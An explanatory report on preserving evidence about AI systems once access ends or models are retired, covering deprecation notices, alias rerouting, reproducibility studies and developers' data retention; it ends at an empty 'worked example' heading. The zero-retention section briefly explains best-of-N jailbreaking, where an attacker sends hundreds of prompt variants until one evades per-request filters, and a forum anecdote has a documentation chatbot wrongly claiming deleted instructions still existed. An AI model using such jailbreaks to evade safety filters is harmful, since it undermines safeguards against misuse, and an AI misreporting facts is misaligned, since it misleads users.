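# Preserving evidence about AI systems after access ends or models are retired

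## How access to an AI system ends and what records exist

Evidence about an AI system is any record that helps establish how the system behaved, such as a saved conversation, test results, a log file, or the model itself. Most widely used systems run on computers that their developers own or rent. Members of the public use them through an app such as ChatGPT, and programmers use them through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send requests to the model and receive its replies. Neither group has a copy of the system, so once the developer ends access, outsiders can no longer question it. Most of the material that would explain its behaviour stays with the developer.

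OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI often withdraw older models as new ones arrive, sometimes within two months of release. Anthropic says in *Model deprecations*, its public list of withdrawals, that it does this to free capacity for new releases, and it concedes that researchers lose access to models they need for ongoing and comparative studies. Auditors checking a published finding and lawyers whose clients acted on a chatbot's advice lose access too.

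### Weights, snapshots and retirement

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and the right software can run the model again. Its behaviour also depends on the surrounding software, which includes the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's words), the routing that decides which model answers, and the filters, tools and settings. Two systems with identical weights can therefore behave quite differently.

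A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model, such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. Developers also offer undated names, called aliases, which they can point to a new model at any time. According to Google's release notes, the alias `gemini-flash-latest` moved to Gemini 3 Flash Preview in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. If a test report names only the alias, readers have to work out from the date which model the tester used.

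A model is deprecated when its developer announces that it will withdraw the model on a stated date. It still works until it is retired, when requests to it stop working. Companies don't always use the words this way. OpenAI's help pages describe GPT-4o as "deprecated in ChatGPT" from the day it stopped being available there, and Google marked Gemini 3.7 Flash "deprecated" on the day it began sending that model's requests to a different one. So readers of a notice can't tell from the word alone whether the model still worked.

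### How access ends

In the narrowest case, only one account is closed. The model still runs for everyone else, so a colleague with their own account can repeat the test. But the former account holder loses access to any chats or logs stored only on the developer's servers.

Developers can also restrict access according to an account's history. On 18 September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before. From 7 May 2026, OpenAI accepted new fine-tuning jobs, which train a model further on a customer's own examples, only from organisations that had run one before. Rules like these prevent newcomers from starting work to check a result, even while the original researcher can continue.

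A research or early-access programme gives selected outsiders access to a model before general release or on special terms. When the programme ends, there may be no public version to use instead, and colleagues outside the programme never had access. The version participants tested may also differ from the one the developer later sells.

A model can be removed from a consumer app but remain available through the API. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It made no change to the API at that time. Business, enterprise and education customers kept GPT-4o until 3 April inside Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. When a user continues an old GPT-4o chat, a newer model answers, and its replies appear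 in the same conversation as GPT-4o's.

The API did not stay open for every version of GPT-4o either. OpenAI's list of API withdrawals, *Deprecations*, gives 17 February as the shutdown date for `chatgpt-4o-latest`, four days after the change in the app. Judging by its name, this was the API version closest to what ChatGPT users had. OpenAI scheduled the May 2024 snapshot to shut down on 23 October.

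Retiring a snapshot also ends API access to it, but what a caller then receives varies by provider. Anthropic's API returns a "not found" error, as Google's cloud platform typically does. On the separate Gemini API, Google often routes the request to a newer model. xAI also redirected requests when it retired eight models. According to its *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*, requests for Grok 3 go to Grok 4.3 with its reasoning effort set to "none", and requests for Grok 4 go to Grok 4.3 at low effort. The old names keep working, so customers need not change any code. This prevents outages for businesses but can ruin a study. A script written to test Grok 3 in April would have run without error in June and collected Grok 4.3's answers instead. Because the requests are billed at Grok 4.3's rates, a researcher might have first noticed the change on the bill.

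A model snapshot can remain available from one provider after another has retired it. Oracle's *xAI Grok 4 (Deprecated)* gives a retirement date of 15 August 2026 on Oracle's cloud, three months after xAI's own. Anthropic notes that Amazon Bedrock and the Claude service managed by Google set their own retirement dates. OpenAI may in some cases sell a customer dedicated capacity to keep using a model after shutdown. An investigator who finds a model gone from the developer's API should also check resellers.

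Whole services close as well. OpenAI scheduled its Videos API and the Sora 2 video models to end on 24 September 2026 and listed no replacement. The closure of its Evals platform, on which customers built and ran tests of models, may cause more trouble for preserving evidence. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that existing tests would become read-only on 31 October and that the platform would close on 30 November. It gave the same closing date for customers' stored prompts. A team that had kept its tests and prompts only on OpenAI's servers therefore had under six months to copy them.

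### How much notice developers give

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and at least three for specialised variants, such as its chat and coding versions. It may retire preview models with much shorter notice, "such as 2 weeks". It also reserves the right to retire models sooner where safety or compliance requires, which matters because investigators will particularly want to examine a model withdrawn over a safety problem. These promises cover only the API. OpenAI gave developers exactly six months' notice before the planned shutdown of its first GPT-5 snapshot on 11 December 2026, while ChatGPT users had 15 days' notice before losing GPT-4o.

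Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models, but states no minimum for models in restricted programmes. Every retirement date it set in 2026 was 60 to 62 days after the announcement, whereas in 2025 it gave Claude Opus 3 about six months. For models still in service, it publishes a tentative earliest retirement date, which is 5 February 2027 for Claude Opus 4.6.

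Google promises at least two weeks' notice for preview models and sets no minimum for stable models, saying only that they "usually don't change". But it gave only 11 days' notice for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, announcing the shutdown on 26 February 2026 and carrying it out on 9 March. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use on 13 August and rerouted its requests on 8 October, with no earlier warning in the release notes.

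Google's published dates can also move in the other direction. In June 2026, Google's *Gemini deprecations* listed 16 October as the earliest possible shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In September Google said that it would serve the 2.5 models "until further notice". It then deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro on 2 November and began routing its requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a third-party feed that republishes Google's notes. The same feed lists Gemini 4 Argon, generally available only since 13 October, for rerouting on 15 December.

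xAI did not date its announcement of the May 2026 retirements on its own page, or state a minimum period there. Some customers counted nine days. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a weblog about AI, put it at "just two weeks". xAI's page supports neither figure.

These public lists are useful but imperfect evidence of what happened when. OpenAI lists `gpt-4-1106-preview` twice, once as shut down on 26 March 2026 and once as due to shut down on 23 October. Anthropic's entry for models it retired in October 2025 recommends Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model from September 2026, as the replacement, so somebody has edited the entry since. Saving a dated copy of the notice and the first failed request would help anyone who may need to prove a retirement date.

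### The kinds of record and who holds them

A model's weights are the only record that allows new experiments on it. The developer alone has them unless it has published them, in which case anyone may have a copy. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights for the long term. The developer also holds most of the surrounding software, but a customer who builds a product on the API writes part of it and should have the system prompt, tool definitions and settings on file.

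A transcript is the full record of the inputs, outputs, tool calls and, where kept, reasoning in one run or conversation. The developer and the user can each hold a copy. An API customer's program receives each reply and can save it, while an app user's history is normally stored only on the developer's servers until the user exports a copy. How long the developer keeps its copy depends on the product and the contract.

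Server-side records exist only on the developer's systems. They include filter decisions, routing logs and hidden reasoning, the part of the model's chain of thought (the text it writes before answering) that users do not see. These records could show why a filter missed a message or which model answered it. Developers also hold internal documents and tests, such as pre-release safety evaluations and correspondence about known faults. Outsiders see these only if the developer publishes them or is compelled to hand them over.

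The last records are copies that outsiders keep themselves, such as screenshots, exported chats, saved API responses, and test questions with their scores. Account tools can add to these. For example, Anthropic lets customers export a usage file broken down by API key and model. The file can show that an account called a given model, but it does not contain the conversations.

The table shows what an outsider can generally still reach in each case without the developer's help or a legal order.

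| Record | Account closed | Research or early-access programme ends | Model leaves the app, stays in the API | Snapshot retired | Whole service closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (use of the model) | Other customers can still run it | Nobody outside, unless a public version exists | Yes, through the API | Only through a reseller or special contract, if at all | Only if the developer offers the model elsewhere |
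| Surrounding software | Others can observe its effects | No, apart from what participants noted | The app's version is gone; the API's remains | No, apart from the customer's own part | No, apart from the customer's own part |
| Transcripts on the developer's servers | Usually lost with the login | Usually lost with the login | Old chats remain, but continue on a newer model | While the account and the retention period last | Until the closing date |
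| Server-side records | No | No | No | No | No |
| Internal documents and tests | Published ones only | Published ones only | Published ones only | Published ones only | Published ones only |
| Outsiders' own copies | Yes | Yes, within the programme's terms | Yes | Yes | Yes, if exported in time |

Published weights change the first row entirely, since a copy on an outsider's own machine goes on working whatever the developer does.

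### Why an API call may not reproduce what app users saw

Someone who read a troubling answer in ChatGPT in January 2026 and now puts the same question to GPT-4o through the API may reach a different system with the same name. "GPT-4o" covered several models. The text model had more than one snapshot, and ChatGPT's voice and image features ran on models that OpenAI describes as similar at base but "ultimately" different from the text model.

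The software around the model also differs. By the time GPT-4o left the app, ChatGPT users could pick a style and tone and adjust warmth and enthusiasm, and OpenAI had introduced age prediction for users under 18 in most markets. An app may also add its own system prompt, search the web or draw on earlier chats. An API request normally includes none of this, and the programmer supplies the instructions. Some developers publish their apps' system prompts, but routing rules and filter settings generally stay private, so an outsider can only approximate the conditions that produced the original answer.

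Agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, are even harder to match. When Google replaced the May 2026 version of its Antigravity agent in September, it changed the agent's tools as well as its name. The old agent rewrote a whole file to make an edit, while the new one replaces a range of lines, so a fault in one version's file handling might never appear in the other.

The model behind an alias and the settings available to users can also change over time. According to xAI's *Release Notes*, the alias `grok-voice-latest` began to point to Grok Voice 3.0 in October 2026, and sessions that used it switched automatically. Researchers have long fixed the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, to make their tests easier to repeat. Anthropic removed that setting from the October 2026 version of its API. Earlier API versions still accept it for older models, but they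 reject any value other than the default for Claude 4.7 and later. Google deprecated the same setting in July.

When sampling is random, a model can answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next. A handful of failed attempts to reproduce a disputed answer through the API is therefore weak evidence that the answer never appeared in the app. Many attempts under known settings would be stronger evidence, but they are possible only while the right snapshot is still available.

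## Which findings can still be checked once a model is gone

After a developer retires a model, outsiders can no longer repeat the experiments described in papers and reports about it. How far a finding can still be checked depends on what it claims and on what the researchers kept.

### Published papers that name a retired model

*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) counts the biomedical papers affected by model retirement. The researchers searched PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, for studies published from January 2022 to March 2026 that applied a named language model to a biomedical task. They used GPT-4o to extract the model names from the abstracts, then looked up the retirement dates of the 50 most common models. This gave them 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers, counting a paper that names three models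 as three mentions.

Commercial closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, made up 77.7% of the mentions. In 3,715 of all the mentions (41.6%), the developer had retired the model before the paper came out or was due to retire it within the following two years. Open-weight models have no retirement date, so the share among commercial closed models alone is about 54%.

In 256 cases the model was no longer available when the paper appeared, so readers never had a chance to repeat the work. The researchers presumably ran their experiments while they still had access, but review and publication took longer than the model remained available. For example, Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.5 after 16 months, and a third of the 172 papers that name it came out after its retirement.

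The study covered only abstracts, and the full papers may identify the model more exactly. A closed model extracted the model names, and two people checked only 50 of its results. Accuracy was 96.2%, and most errors were missed mentions, so the true total is probably somewhat higher. The count excludes papers that gave only "ChatGPT" or "Claude" as the model, although these are the hardest to repeat. It also treats GPT-4o as still active in July 2026, although ChatGPT users lost it in February. Some of the figures disagree (the number of papers on GPT-5 is 182 in one place and 170 in another), but not by enough to change the result.

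The count also depends on planned dates, which companies change. Wolfrath and colleagues listed GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and o1 for retirement on 23 October 2026. Four days later, Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era*, an article for a Brazilian technology magazine, that OpenAI had shut down `gpt-4-0613`, `gpt-4-turbo` and snapshots of o1 and o1-pro. He did not mention GPT-3.5 Turbo, but OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* had set the same date for `gpt-3.5-turbo-0125`, and by 18 November OpenAI no longer listed it among upcoming shutdowns. OpenAI has very probably shut it down too, though a saved error message would be better proof. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo together account for about two in five mentions in the study.

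Google kept Gemini 2.5 Pro available on the Gemini API until 1 December, after its scheduled retirement date of 20 October. Google's cloud platform has its own schedule. According to Google's documentation from May 2026, the platform blocks new access to a stable model one month before retirement, which leaves new users less time to check a result.

GPT-5 was still available in early December 2026, ahead of its planned shutdown on the 11th. According to TecAdmin's guide for programmers, *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), requests from that date on are expected to return an error rather than be rerouted.

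The largest change since the study concerns GPT-4o, its second most common model, which had no retirement date when Wolfrath and colleagues compiled their list. On 14 October, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the two remaining dated snapshots on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, although its policy is to give six for generally available models. GPT-4o alone could add up to 15 percentage points to the 41.6%, but the actual increase will be smaller because papers published before mid-January 2025 fall outside the two-year window.

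### Attempts to repeat published experiments

A study can be hard to repeat even while its model is still available. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers from two 2024 software engineering conferences that reported experiments with language models. Of these, 35 came with no code or data, and another 15 came with materials too incomplete to use.

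The team then focused on the 69 papers that used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of them seemed to have complete materials, and the team could get only five of those to run. The researchers repeated each experiment up to 30 times, or until they had spent $500, and checked whether the published figures fell within the middle 95% of their own results. They could not fully reproduce any of the five. In two, most of the figures they tested fell within that range, and in the other three most did not.

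One of the failed reproductions involved a study of how well models translate programs between programming languages. The study reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly, but fifteen reruns gave averages of roughly 46% to 55%. The original paper did not specify which GPT-4 snapshot was used, so Angermeir and colleagues chose `gpt-4-0613`. They also had to build their own software environment for running the translated programs. The snapshot, the environment, or a mistake in the original study could explain the gap, and the published materials aren't enough to tell which.

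A published result can fall within the new range and still be a poor guide to how the model usually performs if that range is wide. In a study of finding security flaws in code, two-thirds of the published results fell within the new range, but for one set-up the model's precision (the share of its warnings that were correct) varied from 50% to 82% between runs.

Retired models were a problem in at least four of the 18 papers, or five according to Angermeir and colleagues' list of causes. Most of one study ran on `code-davinci-002`, a Codex model that OpenAI withdrew in 2023, so that part can't be repeated. But missing code and data ruled out far more papers than retirement did. The same is probably true of some of the biomedical papers, which few readers could have repeated even with the model still running. Authors can still publish missing code years later, but only the developer can bring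 back a closed model. Angermeir and colleagues deliberately did not ask the original authors for help, so some of the missing material may still exist.

The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computing, gives badges to papers whose materials reviewers have examined, but the badges were not much of a guide to whether those materials would remain usable. About half of the papers with a badge for reusable materials no longer met its requirements a year later. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025) annotated 640 papers on the use of language models in software engineering for *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, and also concluded that a badge often shows that materials exist without guaranteeing that they will run.

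### What saved outputs made possible

One researcher's experience shows how much can still be checked after models are withdrawn if their outputs survive. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) tested language models through a commercial host between 30 May and 11 June 2026. He asked each model to read a prompt and list the rules and conditions in it, repeated the request two to five times, and measured how closely the lists agreed. On 17 August he again queried every model named in the study, including those he had tried and dropped. The host had withdrawn ten of the 15, three on 16 June and seven on 15 July.

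The figure of ten in 15 comes from one host over one summer, so it doesn't show how quickly models disappear in general. Sarkar could still recalculate how the lists differed between runs because he had kept 293 raw outputs. He could also check whether the lists were correct, which the original tests had not addressed, by comparing them with the labels that marked the rules in his test prompts. Roughly one in five of the items that models listed as copied matched no label. Sarkar thinks half the paper would be "unfalsifiable" if he had kept only summary spreadsheets.

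An earlier version of his study had concluded that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible for this task. He later noticed that his program gave up after 60 seconds, which is too short for some models that reason at length before answering. That is the most likely explanation for the failures, but the host had removed the DeepSeek and Zhipu models he had tested, so he could not repeat the failures to confirm this, and he retracted the finding.

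Few researchers keep this much evidence. In October 2026 somebody asked on OpenAI's developer forum for archived outputs, API logs and benchmark data from GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613, an old model snapshot, and nobody had replied by mid-November.

### Matching a claim to the records it needs

The table sets out what can settle each kind of claim after a model has gone.

| Claim | Records that can settle it without the model | What they leave open |
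|---|---|---|
| "It once produced this output" | An authenticated transcript | How often it happens, and why |
| "It did so in 5% of cases" | Every sampled output, with the prompts, settings, scoring rules and sampling method | The rate for other prompts or settings |
| "The new version is safer" | Outputs from both versions on the same test, scored in the same way | Risks the test did not cover |
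| "This instruction caused it" | An experiment, already run and saved, that varied only the instruction | Causes that nobody varied |
| "It learned this in training" | Rarely possible without the training data, and sometimes a new training run | Usually most of the question |

**Single outputs.** Retirement matters least for claims that a model gave a particular output on a particular occasion, because rerunning the model was never a good test of them. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer 5% of the time, ten attempts to reproduce it will all fail about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). Even a successful attempt would show only that the model can give the answer, not that it did so on the day in question. The evidence therefore has to come from the transcript, whether or not the model still runs. The transcript needs to show the date and the model, and there must be some reason to believe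 that nobody has edited it. A matching copy on the developer's servers would be strong support, since the user could not have altered that copy.

Suppose a tester reports 10 harmful answers in 200 attempts, a rate of 5%. If the attempts were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. But the tester may have used 20 prompts ten times each, and all ten harmful answers may have come from the same prompt. In that case the model failed every time on that prompt and never on the others, which is a quite different finding. A reader could learn this only from the individual outputs, each with its prompt. The reader also needs to know how the tester chose the prompts, what happened to failed requests, and how someone decided which answers were harmful.

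Sarkar tested how much these choices affected his own results. He ranked eight models by how consistently they answered, then repeated the ranking on 10,000 random redraws of his prompts. The worst model stayed last in 99% of the usable draws, but each of the top two kept its place in only 68%. He had measured some models more than once, and switching to another equally reasonable rule for combining those measurements moved the overall result by seven percentage points. These checks didn't require a working model, so a critic with the same data could have done them.

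A claim that a model never does something is also a claim about a rate. If a tester saw no harmful answers in 60 attempts, the true rate could still be nearly 5%.

To say that a new version is safer, a tester has to run both versions through the same test, with the same prompts, settings and scoring. Results from one version often don't carry over to another. Angermeir and colleagues reran a study of a technique for helping models summarise computer code. In the original study, the technique did better than a simpler method at summarising Python. In the rerun, on what may have been a later snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the simpler method did better.

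If an older version is gone but its outputs survive, a tester can still compare it with a newer version by running the same prompts on the newer one and scoring both sets of outputs again. This works only if the old settings are on record and the new version accepts them. Testers often use another language model as the scorer. If that model has also been retired, a replacement must score both sets, or a difference between the scorers could look like a difference in safety between the versions.

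Since 1 December, the Gemini API has rerouted requests for `gemini-2.5-pro` to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anyone who compares `gemini-2.5-pro` with `gemini-3.8-flash` there is comparing Gemini 3.8 Flash with itself, and would probably conclude that the two versions are equally safe. In a comparison of apps, a new filter can make an app safer while the underlying model stays the same, so the tester needs to say whether the claim is about the model or the whole app.

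To test whether a line in a system prompt made a chatbot give bad medical advice, investigators can run the model many times with the line and many times without it, then compare the results. Once the model is gone, they can make this comparison only if someone has already run both versions and kept the outputs. The developer's logs can sometimes answer narrower questions about causes, such as why a filter let a message through, without anyone running the model.

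An investigator with a model's weights can show that it reproduces a passage or has a bias, but not which documents the behavior came from. Tracing the source usually requires the training data, and sometimes a second model trained without the documents in question, which would be very expensive for a large model. Outsiders can rarely get the data or train a second model even while a closed model is in service, so they lose little ability to trace sources when it is retired.

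### Whether to base research on open-weight models

Wolfrath and colleagues recommend open-weight models over closed ones for work that must be repeatable for years, such as support for clinical guidelines or submissions to regulators. They want authors to deposit the weights in a permanent archive alongside the paper. This preserves the exact version tested, which no company can then withdraw or quietly change. They also cite studies in which open-weight models performed competitively with closed ones at summarising medical evidence, supporting clinical decisions and extracting findings from radiology reports.

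Findings about open models can also become hard to check. Sarkar's main ranking covered eight open models, but within ten weeks he could no longer query four of them because he had relied on a commercial host. Although he writes that nobody can now re-examine those four, another researcher could run them elsewhere if copies of the weights survive. But the host's software and settings may have affected the original answers, and Sarkar could not verify which weights the host was running. The DeepSeek model he could not test also has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), far too many for an ordinary computer. Researchers who want their findings on open models to remain checkable should therefore keep a copy of the weights and a record of the software that ran them.

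A more basic objection is that many findings are about closed systems because those are the ones people use. If a regulator wants to know whether ChatGPT gives dangerous advice to teenagers, it can't find out by testing Meta's Llama 3. In the biomedical count, OpenAI's models made up 65.7% of mentions, and another 10.1% were of products such as Microsoft Copilot and OpenEvidence that have no public version history. If researchers studied only models they could archive, they would learn least about the systems with the most users, for which outsiders already have little evidence.

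The disagreement arises largely because findings are about different things. Some researchers want to know whether language models in general can do a task, or whether a new technique improves them. An open-weight model is often enough for this, and authors who choose a closed one should explain why. Wolfrath and colleagues themselves used a closed model, `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, to extract the names for their count. It is one of the two snapshots that OpenAI will shut down on 14 January 2027, and their code is available only on request. Anyone who wants to repeat the extraction exactly has until then to obtain the code and run it.

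When a finding is about a particular product, no other model can stand in for it. The researcher has to test that product and accept that the result describes it as it was on a certain date. Sarkar advises researchers who test hosted models to treat the raw outputs as the main result of the work and to date every measurement. Wolfrath and colleagues want journals to require the exact snapshot name, much as clinical studies must report a drug's lot number. That requirement would have saved Angermeir and colleagues some guesswork, although they found no link in their sample between naming the snapshot and better reproducibility. Only five of the studies ran, so they were unlikely to detect one.

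Researchers can also test an open-weight model alongside the closed one. After the closed model is gone, others can still run the open one with the same prompts and scoring and check whether they get its published result. If they do, the test probably worked as described, which makes the saved outputs from the closed model easier to trust. It would not show that those outputs are genuine, so the original tester still needs records that somebody else can authenticate.

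## What developers keep by default and for how long

Developers keep their copy of a conversation, which could corroborate a user's saved transcript, for a limited time, usually 30 days at OpenAI and Anthropic. For API traffic the 30 days start with the request, and for chats in an app they start when the user deletes the chat.

### Consumer chats

OpenAI keeps an ordinary ChatGPT conversation until the user deletes it. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat leaves the user's account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, during which support staff can't restore it. OpenAI may keep a chat longer for security or legal reasons, and the 30-day limit doesn't cover chats that it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account.

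Deleting a chat doesn't always delete the files in it. ChatGPT users can save uploads and generated files to a separate library, where they stay until the user deletes them separately. A letter that someone uploaded during a harmful conversation may therefore remain after the chat is deleted.

Anthropic removes a deleted Claude chat from its storage within 30 days, but the company's *How long do you store my data?* lists longer periods for some data. If automated safety systems flag a chat as breaking the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the systems' scores for up to seven. If a user allows training on their chats, it may keep a de-identified copy for up to five years. It also keeps data associated with feedback for five years, so a user who pressed thumbs-down on a bad answer may have preserved that answer without knowing it.

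Google keeps Gemini app chats for 18 months by default, and users can cut this to three months, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. If a user turns off the Keep Activity setting, Google still keeps chats for 72 hours, according to an automated assessment by Terms.Law (2026) dated 27 June. Once its human reviewers have seen a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it. Google (2025) explained that it stores these copies separately from the user's account, which would make it hard to find a particular person's chat. Google (2026) updated its privacy page on 15 July, so anyone relying on these figures should check them against that version.

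| Record | ChatGPT | Claude (Free, Pro, Max) | Gemini app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chats | Until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes them | 18 months by default |
| Deleted chats | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Reviewed copies remain |
| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | No separate period given | 72 hours with Keep Activity off |
| Flagged or human-reviewed chats | Longer if security or law requires, with no fixed limit | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 | Reviewed chats up to 3 years |

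xAI and Meta set their own terms for Grok and Meta AI. Whichever company is involved, an investigator needs the schedule that applied on the day of the chat. In 2024, for example, Anthropic gave 90 days where it now gives 30, and kept feedback for ten years.

### API and business accounts

OpenAI keeps two kinds of records of API traffic. Its abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts, replies and the results of automated misuse checks. It keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. The second kind, which OpenAI calls application state, is the data it stores to make a feature work.

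How long OpenAI keeps application state depends on the feature used. The Responses API, which OpenAI recommends for new programs, stores each reply for at least 30 days by default, while the Chat Completions interface normally stores nothing beyond the log. Stored conversations, files, batches of requests and tests remain until the customer deletes them.

OpenAI keeps neither kind of record for its transcription service. If the service inserts an invented sentence into a doctor's notes, the only evidence will be whatever the clinic's own software saved. OpenAI also keeps neither record for its moderation tool, which customers use to screen messages, so only the customer can later show what result the tool returned.

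Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. The exceptions are services where the customer controls storage, such as Anthropic's file store, and cases where Anthropic and the customer have agreed otherwise, the law requires longer storage, or Anthropic needs the text to enforce its usage policy.

| Record | OpenAI | Anthropic |
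|---|---|---|
| API prompts and replies | Up to 30 days in logs; some features store them longer | Up to 30 days |
| Saved workplace chats | Until the user deletes them or the organisation's policy removes them | Until the user deletes them |
| Deleted workplace chats | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Temporary workplace chats | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days, unless flagged |
| Flagged content | Longer if law or safety requires, with no fixed limit | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 |

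### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, a developer promises not to store a customer's prompts or the model's replies after it has processed a request. This is available to organisations but not to individual ChatGPT or Claude subscribers. OpenAI must approve each customer, and can apply zero data retention to a whole organisation or a single project. Approved customers can instead choose Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps their text out of the abuse logs but lets features store data as usual.

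Even with zero retention, some records remain. OpenAI still stores whatever a customer puts into features that depend on storage, such as files and saved conversations. It also keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which it must report by law. The customer's audit logs also continue, and OpenAI says these record administrative events, such as changes to users and API keys, but not prompts or replies. They could help show who controlled a key on the day of an incident.

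In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero retention on its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires 30 days' retention for these models from 9 June, on every platform that offers them. By late November Anthropic's *Covered Models* list included versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Anthropic's reason is that some attacks can be detected only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. A filter that checks each request separately and then discards it can't detect the series.

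Many customers, especially in regulated industries, had difficulty using models on these terms. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative for them, in which the customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account. Anthropic's automated systems analyse the data and send any alerts to the customer.

Anthropic planned to introduce the scheme in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, it has let eligible customers use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications. For Fable 5 and 5.1 on Amazon's cloud, this concession lasts until 31 December 2026, according to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, a copy of Amazon's announcement.

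OpenAI said in August that it would continue to offer zero data retention for its frontier models. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests while the text stays in the customer's storage. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores the text on its own servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. In both versions, OpenAI's staff see an alert's category and severity but not the text.

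OpenAI, however, reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models after written notice. It may then store their text in encrypted logs that its staff read only if the law requires it. If it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it may instead keep requests that its classifiers flag and have staff read them.

These schemes are better for investigators than plain zero retention because someone keeps the text for a time, though that may not be the developer. If a bank's AI agent caused harm, the bank might have the only readable copy. When a customer uses a covered Claude model through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, the retained text stays with Amazon or Google.

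### What the schedules and exports leave out

OpenAI's and Anthropic's retention schedules mainly cover prompts, replies, chats and files. Of the server-side records that could explain a bad answer, only filter scores have a stated retention period, which is up to 30 days in OpenAI's API logs and up to seven years at Anthropic for flagged chats. Neither schedule gives a period for hidden reasoning, routing decisions, the company's own system prompt or test-group assignment (which version of a product a user received while the company was comparing several).

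Some of these records may be what OpenAI calls system data, which includes analytics and usage statistics, but OpenAI gives no retention period for system data either. Anthropic may count hidden reasoning as part of a model's output, but its retention schedules don't make this clear. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a routing log from last spring still exists.

Neither company commits in its schedule to including any of these records in a user's data export. Users should expect a copy of their chats and check whether it includes dates and model names. They also need to export before deleting anything, because a deleted ChatGPT conversation disappears from the account immediately.

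Organisations with ChatGPT Enterprise can copy records into their own archives through OpenAI's Compliance API, but only while the records are active. Once a user deletes a library file or it expires, a request for it may return the error "File not found in workspace", although OpenAI may hold a backup for up to 30 more days. Some files that nobody saved to the library expire after 48 hours. An organisation that starts copying files only after an incident may already have lost them.

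### What happens to stored data when a product closes

OpenAI's Assistants API let programmers build chatbots whose instructions, settings and conversation histories stayed on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI closed it on 26 August 2026 after a year's notice. Requests for old conversations, which the API called threads, no longer work. According to OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide*, programmers who need earlier messages must use copies that their own applications stored.

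In *Recovering an Assistant's instructions after the Assistants API shutdown* (2026), a post on OpenAI's forum, a programmer described how their company's help bot had stopped working. A former colleague had written the bot's instructions in OpenAI's dashboard, and nobody had saved them elsewhere. Every attempt to fetch them returned a "not found" error. The programmer could still read the vector store, the searchable index of the bot's documents. OpenAI's documentation chatbot had said that the instructions were still available, and the programmer spent some time disproving this.

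Other users suggested checking old logs, because the API used to return an assistant's full instructions when a run started. One found what they needed in Langfuse, a separate tool that had been recording their calls. Another tried the logs without success. Logs like these may be an investigator's only remaining evidence of what a business had told its chatbot to do.

The errors show that customers have lost access, but not that OpenAI has deleted the data. In November, more than two months after the shutdown, OpenAI stated that it keeps Assistants objects "indefinitely" unless the customer deletes them. That statement may be left over from before the shutdown. If it is accurate, OpenAI holds conversations that its customers can no longer read and may no longer be able to delete.

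OpenAI's migration guide recommended turning each assistant into a stored prompt, but OpenAI was also due to shut down stored prompts on 30 November, along with Agent Builder, a tool for assembling agents.

People who relied on OpenAI indirectly had much less warning. OpenWidget, which makes chat windows for websites, told customers on 19 August that it would switch off its assistant on 25 August and that they should export their chat history from OpenAI before the 26th (*Our OpenAI Assistants Integration Is Going Away*, 2026). A website visitor who had received bad advice from one of these bots would have had no OpenAI account from which to export the chat.

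OpenAI was clearer about deletion when it closed Sora, its video app, on 26 April. In *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the company invites users to export their videos and says it will permanently delete their data after any final export period. Programmers who used the Videos API, which closed on 24 September, had 48 hours to download each video, and OpenAI kept its own copies for another 30 days to monitor abuse. If it followed that policy, it deleted the last copies by late October, except any it needed to keep longer.

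### A worked example

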